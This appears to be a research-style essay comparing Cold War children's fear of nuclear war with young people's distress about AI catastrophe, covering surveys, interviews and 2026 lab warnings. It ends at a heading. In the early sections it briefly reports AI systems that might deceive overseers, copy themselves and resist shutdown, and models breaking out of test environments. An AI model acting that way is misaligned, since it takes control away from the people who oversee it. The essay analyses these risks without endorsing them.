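# Children's fear of nuclear war in the Cold War and young people's distress over AI catastrophe: what the comparison shows

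## The two fears and the terms of the comparison

Between the 1950s and the end of the Cold War, many children and teenagers told researchers that they worried about nuclear war, dreaded it, or had lost hope in the future because of it. The term nuclear fear covers all of these reactions. AI doom distress is distress at the thought that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Psychiatrists, teachers and survey researchers studied nuclear fear on and off for about three decades, and argued about it for nearly as long. Research on AI doom distress has barely begun. The two are worth comparing because in both cases adults with inside knowledge said in public, where children could hear them, that something people had built might end civilisation.

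### Two periods of nuclear fear

Researchers paid most attention to nuclear fear in the early 1960s and the early to middle 1980s. The historian van Lente (2023), in *Children, adults and nuclear fear, 1945-1985*, identifies nearly the same periods for the Netherlands as times when the threat was especially acute.

The earlier wave followed a decade of civil defence. In the 1950s the US government used a cartoon turtle named Bert to teach schoolchildren how to protect themselves. The Appendix's *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids*, a history of children's place in the nuclear debate, describes cartoons that likened radiation burns to sunburn and recommended a picnic blanket as cover. The danger grew in 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and set off the largest bomb in history, and President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters.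 In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments were close to war for thirteen days. The following summer they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Public attention faded, although the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until 1986.

By the early 1980s relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had worsened again. The Reagan administration did little about arms control in its first term, preferring to enlarge the arsenal and plan missile defences. The Soviet Union and NATO both built up their nuclear forces in Europe, and American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* described the dire effects of nuclear war in 1982, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned a mass readership about nuclear winter the following year. Half of the American organisations that worked on peace, disarmament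 and nuclear weapons dated from Reagan's first term, according to a historian cited in The Appendix. Tension eased only in the second half of the decade, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

Children had been afraid before 1980, but according to The Appendix, adults only then began to acknowledge the fear in public and use it in politics. Psychiatrists brought children to testify before Congress, and critics accused them of turning the young into hostages to ideology. Some of the people who gathered the evidence had also taken a side in this dispute. The two peaks reflect the amount of research as well as the danger, so a decade with few studies is weak evidence that children were less afraid.

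### What AI catastrophe means

Researchers use "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a future in which people have permanently lost the power to run their own affairs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that "doom" is a catch-all for several routes to these outcomes. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. An AI system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Or AI might improve AI so fast that nobody could follow or contain the process.

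The argument about loss of control begins with how AI is built. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data and adjust the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot be certain how it will act in a new situation. Getting it to act reliably on human goals and values is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for systems much more capable than people. Meanwhile, AI does more and more of the work of building AI. Scientific American reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has claimed that systems may soon design and build their own successors with little human input. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement. If each generation builds a stronger one, the outcome could be superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have a reason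 to stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach those goals once off, and it might be able to stop them.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die.

Recent events support part of this chain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). These incidents are good evidence that the builders do not fully control the systems they already have, but they do not show whether runaway improvement will follow.

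The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that it will. He describes today's AI agents as ordinary programs that ask a language model what to do next, carry out the answer, and repeat. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He does not believe these agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do serious harm and wants the companies to stop building them. Newport and the people he criticises therefore disagree mainly about how far the present technology can go. Rapid gains over the past year in autonomy, hacking and AI research itself make it hard to be confident about any limit, but they do not settle whether control would fail.

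### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

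In his most repeated sentence, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check what he says about the executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, restates his charge as being that the safety work cannot withstand the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon did not allege that the work was fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would. According to Calcalist, he also thinks that a temporary ban on improving models may eventually be necessary.

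Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Because he gave up those shares, it is harder to read the post as an attempt to talk up Anthropic's value before its stock-market listing. He also saw the company from the inside only briefly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His claim that the company was trying its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's verdict on it, so he was supporting the warning about the danger more than the accusation. Many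 retellings also left out that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. His concern, as quoted by Gaydio, is AI using its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". He did not explain how people would die, according to a BBC report that Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces.

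A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned.

These statements are easy to confuse. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, and only Hubinger gave a probability. A teenager who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of death by 2030 would have combined two claims into one that neither man made. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* made this mistake easier by introducing the researchers as warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade".

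Hubinger's figure is what AI researchers call a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Other experts' estimates range from far lower to far higher. Unlike an airline's safety figures, which are based on crash records, none of these estimates is based on a record of past AI catastrophes. Axios notes that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while a listener outside hears odds that nobody would accept from an aircraft. The huge audience for Coxon's post does not make it truer than the earlier warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, with which Lichtenberg (2026) compares it in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

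### Distress, anxiety and disorder

AI anxiety is a broader term than AI doom distress because it also covers unease about jobs, schoolwork and feeling replaceable. In Futurism's *AI Anxiety*, Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, says clients ask where they fit now, or what they can offer that AI cannot. These are questions about a person's worth in a world that survives. A computer science student who spoke to Moneywise listed job losses and "existential risks" separately among the headlines that reach young people, though the same person can worry about both.

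Research instruments often fail to separate fear of AI catastrophe from other worries about AI. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, for example, uses the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire of 21 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Its four subscales cover learning to use AI, job replacement, "sociotechnical blindness" (one item concerns becoming dependent on AI) and unease at humanlike machines. None measures fear of extinction. A student can score high because of fears about the job market alone, so reports of rising AI anxiety are weak evidence of distress about AI catastrophe.

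Neither nuclear fear nor AI doom distress is a psychiatric diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively about a number of different things on most days for at least six months, finds the worry hard to control, and suffers marked distress or trouble in daily life because of it. A child who sleeps badly for a week after a frightening news story does not meet that description, but a teenager who has stopped going to school and whose dread of AI is one of many worries might. The diagnosis does not depend on whether the threat is real, so a person can have a disorder and also be afraid of something dangerous.

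### Six points of comparison

The two cases can differ in six respects that bear on how a young person feels and on what adults can usefully do.

- Source of fear: what the young person thinks will happen. A nuclear explosion is one kind of event, and people had photographs of Hiroshima. AI catastrophe has several possible routes and no precedent.
- Expert agreement: whether specialists accept that the catastrophe could happen, and how likely they think it is.
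- Sense of control: a person's belief that their own or collective action can affect the outcome. Researchers also call it efficacy.
- Timescale: whether disaster could come on any afternoon, as with missiles, or lies some years off at a date that forecasters dispute.
- Media: how the threat reaches the young, and in what form.
- Support: what parents, teachers and therapists offer a frightened child.

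A person can rate one danger higher than another and still feel less helpless about it. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, an opinion newsletter, Hopkins (2026), who remembers the Cold War drills, calls AI a worse threat than nuclear weapons because a warhead needs a human decision to launch it, does not improve itself and never had a market driving its development. Yet Hopkins also thinks AI is the more solvable problem, because the leading developers are a handful of American companies whose staff share a language and a labour market. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because those companies are also racing Chinese ones.

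### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews, drawings and therapists' reports show what children imagine and how they describe it. Families who come to a clinic or volunteer for an interview are unlikely to be typical, so we cannot use this evidence to estimate how many children feel the same.

Survey results depend heavily on wording. In an unprompted question, researchers ask what someone worries about without naming the threat. In a prompted question, they name nuclear war or AI and ask how worrying it is, which tends to bring out more worry. Results depend just as much on who is surveyed. A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to reach, so it can't represent the whole population. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who found very little nuclear fear in his own interviews with children, objected that other researchers had studied too many children from wealthy families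 and the homes of anti-nuclear activists, as The Appendix recounts. Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of a nationally representative sample of US high-school seniors, largely avoids this problem. But it began in 1975, too late for the Cuban missile crisis, and its main sample leaves out younger children.

Some researchers studied whether young people's fear was linked to their mental health. A link could mean that dread of war made teenagers depressed, that depressed teenagers dreaded more things, or that trouble at home produced both. Following the same people over time helps narrow down these explanations, but it rarely settles the cause.

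Van Lente points out that conversations between parents and children have left hardly any trace. Historians do have plenty of advice from psychiatrists, doctors and educators, along with fiction for the young, so they know much more about what experts told parents to say than about what parents said.

Nearly all of this evidence is thin or missing for distress over AI doom. No survey series comparable to Monitoring the Future has tracked it over time, and remarks to journalists, such as the student's in Moneywise, illustrate the feeling but don't measure it.

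### The trouble with hindsight

Anyone who reads the nuclear record today knows that the war did not come, but nobody in 1983 knew whether it would. That autumn the ABC television network showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and sent schools a discussion guide. One exercise invited people to agree or disagree that Americans worry about too many things "which may never come to pass". That was an open question then, but a modern reader can hardly help answering it with hindsight. Hindsight makes frightened children look misled and calm adults look wise, when both were guessing. It also affects how people remember the period. The writer Alexander Zaitchik has described how glimpses of the film spoiled his ninth birthday party, but he wrote as an adult who knew that the war had not come.

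The peace that followed is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels, because people may have survived by luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year, the chance of forty years without one would still have been about two in three (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). At 2 per cent a year, it would have been a little less than half.

The outcome of the Cold War is not evidence about the danger from AI. Peace held because of particular leaders, weapons and accidents, whereas the danger from superintelligence depends on whether anyone can build it and align it. So "they said that about the bomb too" does not answer a worried teenager, and the near misses of the Cold War are no reason to think Hubinger's estimate is too low. The outcome also doesn't change what children felt in 1962 or 1983, or whether talking about it helped them, although researchers could follow those children into adulthood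 only because the missiles were never launched.

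## What young people say they fear, from interviews, drawings and therapists' reports

### How researchers asked

In 1962 researchers in New York tested whether children would bring up nuclear war without being prompted. They asked 311 children aged 10 to 17 to write about how the world might change in the next ten years or so and how they would like it to change, and to make three wishes. About a third of the children lived in very poor districts, another third came from lower-middle and middle-class families, and the rest went to private schools. The psychologist Escalona (1964) reported in *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* that 218 of them, or 70 per cent, wrote about war or peace.

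The children also expected flying cars, trips to the moon and robots, and one 11-year-old described a machine that tells you each day what you should do. Children from poor districts wished for clean streets, flowers and enough food. War came up alongside all these subjects, so it is hard to dismiss it as something the researchers suggested. Still, the questions were not entirely neutral. The researchers tried four versions of the questionnaire and asked at least one child whether anything could keep "the bad things" from happening. Some children also answered in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis.

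Milton Schwebel, another psychologist, asked about war directly instead. In the same years he surveyed more than 3,000 students, from third-graders to college freshmen, on whether they thought there would be a war, whether they cared and why, and what they thought of fallout shelters. *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986) reports that almost half expected a war in their lifetime and feared nuclear disaster. The students who knew most about nuclear war were more likely to be afraid of it, but also more optimistic about peace.

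Researchers then largely dropped the subject until the late 1970s, when the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee gave questionnaires to high-school students in three cities. In 1978 students in the Boston area wrote answers to open-ended questions, such as what the word "nuclear" brought to mind. Four years later Lisa Goodman, Mack, Beardslee and Roberta Snow interviewed 31 Boston-area teenagers once each. Beardslee (1986) concedes in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* that the sample was too small to be representative, though the team had not picked the teenagers for their views on nuclear weapons. The interviewers were not detached. Snow, for example, led the Boston work of Educators for Social Responsibility, a group that wanted schools to teach about nuclear war.

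A much larger body of writing comes from Norway and Sweden. In 1984 and 1985, Raundalen and Finnoy asked about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 19 to rank ten world problems and then write about the future (*Scandinavian Youth View the Future*, 1986). The list included nuclear weapons, so the pupils had seen them mentioned before they started writing. Some school authorities found the theme so upsetting that they refused to allow the survey, so the researchers could not get a random sample.

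### Death and the loss of family

Many children wrote about everyone dying rather than about their own death. One Boston student remembered learning in junior high school that a single bomb could destroy "every human being in my whole world". A child in New York answered "We be dead" when asked about the next ten years.

Other children imagined surviving, but the lives they pictured were not much better. A 10-year-old girl wrote that people would live in the ground, be different colours and have long feet and hands. An 11-year-old worried that children who grew up underground would be weak unless they had a lot of light.

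We know about younger children's fears mostly from remarks that adults overheard. Time magazine collected some of these in the early 1960s. One child had heard from a friend's father that "Krewship", the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, was going to blow up all their houses, and another announced that the snow was poisoned. Twenty years later, the only evidence Beardslee could cite on children under 11 came from videotaped classroom discussions, clinicians' case reports and teachers' accounts. A later review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, still found little research on young children.

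The fear of losing one's parents is harder to isolate. When researchers in California and Toronto had teenagers rate a list of worries, the teenagers rated a parent's death above nuclear war, but they could have been thinking of cancer or a car crash. A comparison of 293 Soviet and 200 American children comes closer, because it covered whether they thought their families would survive a nuclear war. The Soviet children, who had little faith in civil defence, were less likely to think so.

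### Adults and the future

Escalona thought the worst harm came from what children saw in the adults around them. She argued that children learn how to be adults by identifying with parents and teachers, most of whom were either avoiding the subject or visibly helpless. Adolescents also give up the security of childhood because adult life looks worth having, and they lose that reason if they expect disaster. She took this account of growing up from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. Her theory is plausible and the children's answers fit it, but they don't test it, because the questions she describes were about the world rather than the children's parents, and she had formed her conviction from preliminary observations.

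In later studies young people made the complaint themselves. A Boston student wrote in 1978 that the nuclear threat had shown "how stupid some adults can be". Norwegian and Swedish pupils accused the older generation of "playing with our future", and about one in ten had lost all trust in politicians and democracy. Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) found that, among 270 adolescents in the American Midwest, those who felt most threatened were also the most critical of how adults were looking after the world. The Scandinavian pupils also agreed that they did not talk to adults about any of this. The anger and the silence are well documented, but it is less certain whether the young felt abandoned or whether adults who felt guilty read abandonment into what they said. The Appendix describes how adults came to hear children's nuclear fears as admonishments.

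The children who spoke in public are the hardest to interpret. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) reports that 11-year-old Jessica Fiedler of Iowa told a House of Representatives committee, "I want a future, too." She may well have meant it, but someone had selected her to say it. Republicans on the committee had objected strongly to hearing from her and two other children.

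Doubt about the future also affected what teenagers said about their own plans. In the Boston interviews, some intended to move away from the cities because of the threat, and a few had decided not to have children. *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children*, by the West German psychoanalyst Richter (1987), gives these teenagers' ages as 14 to 19. It also relays an observation, however, that some of them seemed to live "on two different planes", planning quite normally while expecting destruction. In Scandinavia, more than a fifth of the pupils saw no sense in a long education or training. Some thought it pointless to stay off drugs and alcohol if the world was about to end.

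Not all of this should be attributed to the bomb. The Scandinavian pupils ranked unemployment second among the world's problems, and a 17-year-old with no prospect of a job has another reason to think training is a waste of time. No one checked what these teenagers went on to do, and Beardslee acknowledged that researchers had little evidence about how such attitudes affected behaviour.

### Coles and the question of class

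The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who complained that his colleagues had sampled too many children of wealthy or activist parents, had spent several years doing his own interviews. According to a 1984 report in The Harvard Crimson, he said he had talked to some 100 children 25 to 30 times each, another 200 about five times each, and about 35 teachers. He wanted to learn how much the bomb mattered to children compared with everything else in their lives. Pueblo children in New Mexico were more sceptical of the "Anglo World" than interested in its weapons. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about heroin, alcohol and a future without work. Coles found real fear of the bomb among some well-to-do children.

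He also mistrusted how others had gathered their evidence. He said that reporters and some social scientists did quick interviews the morning after children had watched a television drama about nuclear war, and believed whatever they heard. Some anti-nuclear doctors explained people's calm as "denial", a refusal to face reality. He objected to this idea too, because frightened and cheerful children would both confirm it and nothing could count against it.

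Coles's own method was also open to criticism. Beardslee pointed out that Coles's written account does not explain how he chose the children, what he told them the interviews were about, or how he decided whom to quote. Thirty conversations with one child are a good way to understand that child, but Coles may still have picked unusual children.

Escalona's results from twenty years earlier bear on this dispute because she asked children from very different backgrounds the same kinds of question. War was mentioned by 39 per cent of her poorest groups, 62 per cent of the lower-middle-class children, 77 per cent of the middle-middle-class children and all of the upper-middle-class children, which supports Coles. But the poor children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic about it as the others, and the 39 per cent excluded a small group of 12- and 13-year-olds from Harlem, who were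 the gloomiest in the study. Escalona's explanation was that poverty, gangs and school grades left many poor children less "room" for a remote danger. Coles was probably right that poorer children brought up the bomb less often, but there is less support for his conclusion that they were not afraid of it. Later national surveys did not find that worry was confined to the well-off.

### Children's drawings and poems in 2026

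Children continued to fear nuclear war after the Cold War. In 2026 Patrícia Nabuco Martuscelli, Leonardo Bandarra, Katie Salari and Will Dalziel published a study of children's drawings and poems from the archive of Never Such Innocence, a British charity. The children were responding to the subject of war in general, but nuclear war appeared in their work. According to the University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children’s Nuclear Anxiety*, they treated it as a threat to the whole planet, and some felt responsible for a world that adults were mismanaging.

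This is good evidence that the fear persists because, as with Escalona's evidence, the children raised the subject themselves. It does not show how strong the fear is. A mushroom cloud is a familiar symbol of the end of the world, and a child can draw one without worrying about it. Children whose work reaches an archive about war may also have thought about war more than their classmates, and Salari and Dalziel work for the charity that holds the archive. The researchers also argue that adults' silence can make children more anxious. They may be right, but the drawings can't show this because they don't record what the children's parents did or did not say.

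### What exists on AI

Nobody seems to have published interviews with teenagers about AI catastrophe that match even the 31 Boston interviews. The available evidence is a handful of therapists' remarks, some writing by young people about chatbots, and one commentary in a medical journal.

The therapists mostly describe adults, or clients in general. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times in autumn 2026 that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even among clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes her and another therapist, Mark Wilkes, who calls the feeling "techistential dread", a kind of vertigo in which people wonder whether the next advance will bring opportunities or threaten human thriving.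 "Existential" can refer to the survival of the species or to the meaning of one person's life, and a therapist who uses the word may be hearing about either from clients.

Therapists also heard about nuclear fears in the 1980s, and in 1986 the psychoanalyst Hanna Segal gave a paper in London on patients who had talked about theirs in analysis. In *Splitting Atomic Minds*, Proctor (2024) describes how Segal struggled to stay neutral with patients while campaigning publicly against nuclear weapons. Therapists who talk to reporters about AI may also have strong opinions about it, and these could affect which remarks they notice and remember.

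Young people's own accounts deal mainly with using AI. The journalist Wilkins describes how information scientists at Drexel University read hundreds of Reddit posts by adolescent chatbot users, many of whom feared what the chatbots were doing to their minds. At the top of his article is the line "I want to have my normal brain back." *Navigating GenAI* (2025), by a tenth-grader and her mother, a researcher, describes how the girl used ChatGPT to learn outside school. Neither source is about extinction, and young people's accounts of that fear amount to little more than passing remarks, such as the one by the student in Moneywise.

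Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, come closest to describing distressed teenagers in a clinic. They write that providers have begun to hear young people say they feel replaceable or unnecessary, and that some adolescents feel inadequate after watching AI do better creative or intellectual work than they can. But their paper is a commentary with no data or descriptions of individual patients, and it discusses irrelevance much more than death.

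For what teenagers themselves report, Edgington and Nelson rely on one source, an article by R. Koziarski called "ChatGPT is smarter than me", which they place in the second issue of *Adolescent Research Review* for 2023. A search for that title does not find the article, though it may still exist, since the reference list could have the title or journal wrong. The date is also surprisingly early, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which would have left researchers very little time to collect young people's stories, write them up and get them through review. Until somebody produces the article, Edgington and Nelson's claim about what teenagers report is best treated as their own impression.

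Like Escalona, Edgington and Nelson explain the distress using Erikson's idea that adolescents are building an identity. They argue that AI disrupts this by outdoing a student's best efforts. The theory could explain distress over both a bomb that might kill everyone and a program that writes better essays, so it is useful for thinking about why either might upset a 15-year-old, but it is poor evidence that either has done so.

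### Comparing the two fears

Children had a shared picture of the nuclear explosion but several competing ideas of what came afterwards. Their answers therefore only partly support the common assumption that nuclear fear, unlike distress over AI doom, had a definite picture behind it. Everybody knew the mushroom cloud. A writer in The Nation's *How to Imagine the End of the World* recalls drawing one during a dull class at 15, in the middle of an otherwise blank Pacific Ocean, and finding it hard to imagine what a war with such weapons would be like. When the Boston students wrote down what "nuclear" brought to mind, they mentioned explosions and death, but also smokestacks, pollution, red warning lights, and "stars, planets, space, darkness". Some of these images suit a power station better than a war. Wertsch (2025), in *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, argues that film and television have kept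 reusing three basic stories about nuclear war, each with a different ending. One ends in destruction, judgement and renewal, and another in human extinction.

Nobody has collected young people's drawings of AI catastrophe, so we don't know whether they have a mental image of it. A teenager would probably find it harder to picture than a bomb, because it could happen in several ways. But teenagers might equally have settled on a single scene from a film.

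Many of the older Cold War children in these studies feared the weapons and the people in charge of them, on whichever side. The University of Sheffield's contrast between today's children, who fear for the planet, and earlier generations, whose fears often centred on particular enemy nations, is therefore less well supported. Small children repeated what they had heard about Khrushchev and the Russians. But only 11 of Escalona's 311 blamed communism or its leaders for the danger, and even those children felt sympathy for people in communist countries. Most thought that nations, their own included, had to learn to get along. Raundalen and Finnoy listed "Russia" separately from nuclear weapons among ten problems for pupils to rank. In the first 1,800 or so responses, 53 per cent of pupils ranked nuclear weapons first and 3 per cent ranked Russia first, although the sample included children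 who lived near the Soviet border. Escalona thought that blaming communism was more common in other groups than in hers, and children in New York in 1962 may have differed from those in places such as Texas.

This makes the two cases more alike. A teenager looking for someone to blame for the threat from AI can easily identify companies and their chief executives, even though AI has no equivalent of Khrushchev. Some of the companies' own staff have accused them of gambling with everyone's lives.

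The two generations differ much more clearly in their daily contact with what they fear. The teenagers in Boston said that newspapers and television reminded them of the arms race, so they could at least put down the paper. Teenagers now use AI for homework, and the Reddit posts suggest that this is itself a source of worry. An adult's advice to stop using it may help a young person who fears for their own concentration, but it doesn't relieve the larger fear of extinction, because the laboratories will carry on regardless.

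The last contrast is that distress over AI mixes the fear of death with the fear of having no purpose. The Scandinavian essays show that Cold War teenagers also felt education was pointless, but their reason was that they might not live to use it. The teenagers Edgington and Nelson have in mind expect to live, but suspect that nobody will need them. Either fear can lead a teenager to say "there's no point in studying", so a parent or therapist has to ask which one is behind it. For the same reason, readers often can't tell which fear lies behind a quotation about despair over AI in a newspaper or online forum.

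### How common the fear is

Escalona's study shows why we cannot use this kind of evidence to estimate how many young people are afraid. She would have reported that every child thinks about war if she had visited only the private schools, and that most do not if she had visited only the poorest districts and missed Harlem. She wrote that her material allowed no general conclusions, "not even about New York City". All 31 teenagers interviewed by the Boston team said that nuclear weapons intruded on their lives every day, but they had come to an interview about nuclear weapons.

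Therapists' reports are weaker evidence of how common the fear is. If AI comes up every day in Thompson's practice, that could mean that many of her clients are worried, or that a few are and return to it each week. Her clients also live where people build the technology. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports a finding from the therapy company Thriveworks that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. That figure isn't usable either, because Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, its question covered AI in general, and the result is for Americans as a whole, not young people specifically.

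Researchers could still use Escalona's question today, because it mentions neither bombs nor computers and a class could answer it in a single lesson. Until they ask it of a broad sample of today's children, we cannot say how many would write about AI, or whether those who did would describe a catastrophe or a machine that tells them what to do each day.

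## How many young people were worried, from surveys

### The first questionnaires

In 1977, the American Psychiatric Association formed a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. As part of its work, John Mack and William Beardslee surveyed 1,143 students at public and private high schools in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. About 40 per cent of the students had become aware of the nuclear threat by age 12. Most of the 1980 group thought a nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely, according to The Harvard Crimson (1984).

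These figures don't show how many American teenagers were afraid. The team did not choose the schools systematically, although it had whole classes fill in the form rather than relying on volunteers, who might have been more worried than their classmates. All the questions were about nuclear issues, so students could tell what interested the researchers and had no way to say that exams or unemployment bothered them more. Beardslee treats the results as preliminary, a source of hypotheses for later studies.

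Other people soon handed out similar questionnaires. In 1982 Educators for Social Responsibility distributed thousands at a "Day of Dialogue", a senior at Newton North High School in Massachusetts got replies from 950 schoolmates, and a city physician in Akron, Ohio, surveyed more than 700 students. All three surveys found worry about nuclear war. But the 950 replies describe only one school, and combining several convenience samples doesn't make them representative of young people in general.

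The New Jersey survey in *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* was much larger, with 10,720 high school students. Half felt anxious about an accidental war and expected a major nuclear blast. A quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Twice as many students expected a blast as expected a war involving their own country, so many must have had an accident or a foreign war in mind. The large sample makes the percentages precise for New Jersey, but teenagers elsewhere may have felt differently. The survey is more useful for comparing groups within the state. Answers were similar across economic backgrounds and types of school, which is hard to reconcile with Robert Coles's view that the fear belonged mainly to the well-off.

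### Monitoring the Future

Monitoring the Future is the best American evidence because it sampled students at random. Each spring, Jerald Bachman and his colleagues at the University of Michigan used a three-stage random procedure to pick about 130 public and private high schools in 48 states. Between 77 and 85 per cent of students in the selected classes answered, giving 16,662 to 18,924 seniors a year between 1976 and 1982. The survey also covered drugs, marriage, jobs and many other topics, so it did not especially attract students who wanted to talk about nuclear war.

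One question asked seniors how often they worried about various problems facing the nation, including the "chance of nuclear war". They could answer never, seldom, sometimes or often. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 per cent in the class of 1976 to 31.2 per cent in the class of 1982, while the share who never worried about it fell from 19.9 to 4.6 per cent. Girls' answers changed in a similar way.

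Even with a good sample, the share of young people reported as worried depends on which answers count as worry, so people on opposing sides can quote correct figures from the same question. In 1982, 31 per cent of boys worried often, but the figure rises to 95 per cent if those who "seldom" worried are included.

*High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996), in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, gives yearly figures for following the trend after 1982, but they cover boys and girls together and count both "often" and "sometimes" answers. The 69.4 per cent for 1984 therefore does not mean that worry had doubled in two years. The table gives these combined percentages, along with those for two other worries from the same list.

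| Graduating class | Nuclear war | Crime and violence | Race relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 43.1 |
| 1985 | 64.5 | 82.3 | 43.4 |
| 1986 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 43.4 |
| 1987 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 44.2 |
| 1988 | 57.3 | 83.9 | 53.3 |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 86.3 | 53.6 |
| 1990 | 45.1 | 88.8 | 57.1 |
| 1991 | 41.5 | 88.1 | 59.4 |
| 1992 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 68.7 |
| 1993 | 28.8 | 90.8 | 75.4 |
| 1994 | 27.9 | 92.7 | 71.6 |
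| 1995 | 20.0 | 90.2 | 68.9 |
| 1996 | 21.6 | 90.1 | 70.7 |

Nuclear war was the second most common of eleven worries among seniors in 1984 and the second least common in 1996. Worry about crime and race relations rose over the same period, so seniors had not become more carefree in general. The largest one-year drop in worry about nuclear war, almost 11 points, came between the spring of 1986 and the spring of 1987, before the superpowers signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles and well before the Berlin Wall came down. The United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads in 1995, when one senior in five worried about nuclear war at least sometimes. So the worry seems to have followed relations between the two governments more closely than the number of weapons.

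The earlier rise is harder to interpret because other worries grew with it. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, which covers the classes of 1975 to 1984, found that the last few classes also worried more about achieving the family life and material comfort they hoped for, and put more weight on job security, status and income. Some of the increase in nuclear worry may have been part of a gloomier mood, though that probably doesn't fully explain a fourfold increase among boys.

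The survey also asked seniors whether they agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime. Between 1976 and 1982, agreement rose from 23.1 to 35.3 per cent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 per cent among girls. No other question in the nuclear record comes as close to asking about human extinction, but it has flaws. A student who feared only germ warfare would have agreed. People tend to agree with survey statements, and most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

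These answers also bear on Coles's argument about class. In 1982, 46 per cent of Black seniors and 34 per cent of white seniors agreed with the statement about annihilation, and seniors who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. If the fear had been a fashion among wealthy families, white seniors and those planning to go to college should have been more pessimistic than the others.

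*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* reports that seniors tended to decide that the threat was not imminent rather than become fatalistic about it. Someone who decides this can still expect annihilation within their lifetime. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, by Diamond and Bachman, later distinguished frequent worry ("nuclear concern") from hopelessness ("nuclear despair").

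Monitoring the Future measured how often high school seniors worried, but not how much the worry distressed them. A student who followed the news and thought about arms control twice a week might have ticked "often" without being distressed. The survey also missed teenagers who had dropped out before their final year. It is good evidence of a trend in concern among 17- and 18-year-olds, but much weaker evidence of how many were distressed.

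### How wording changes the answer

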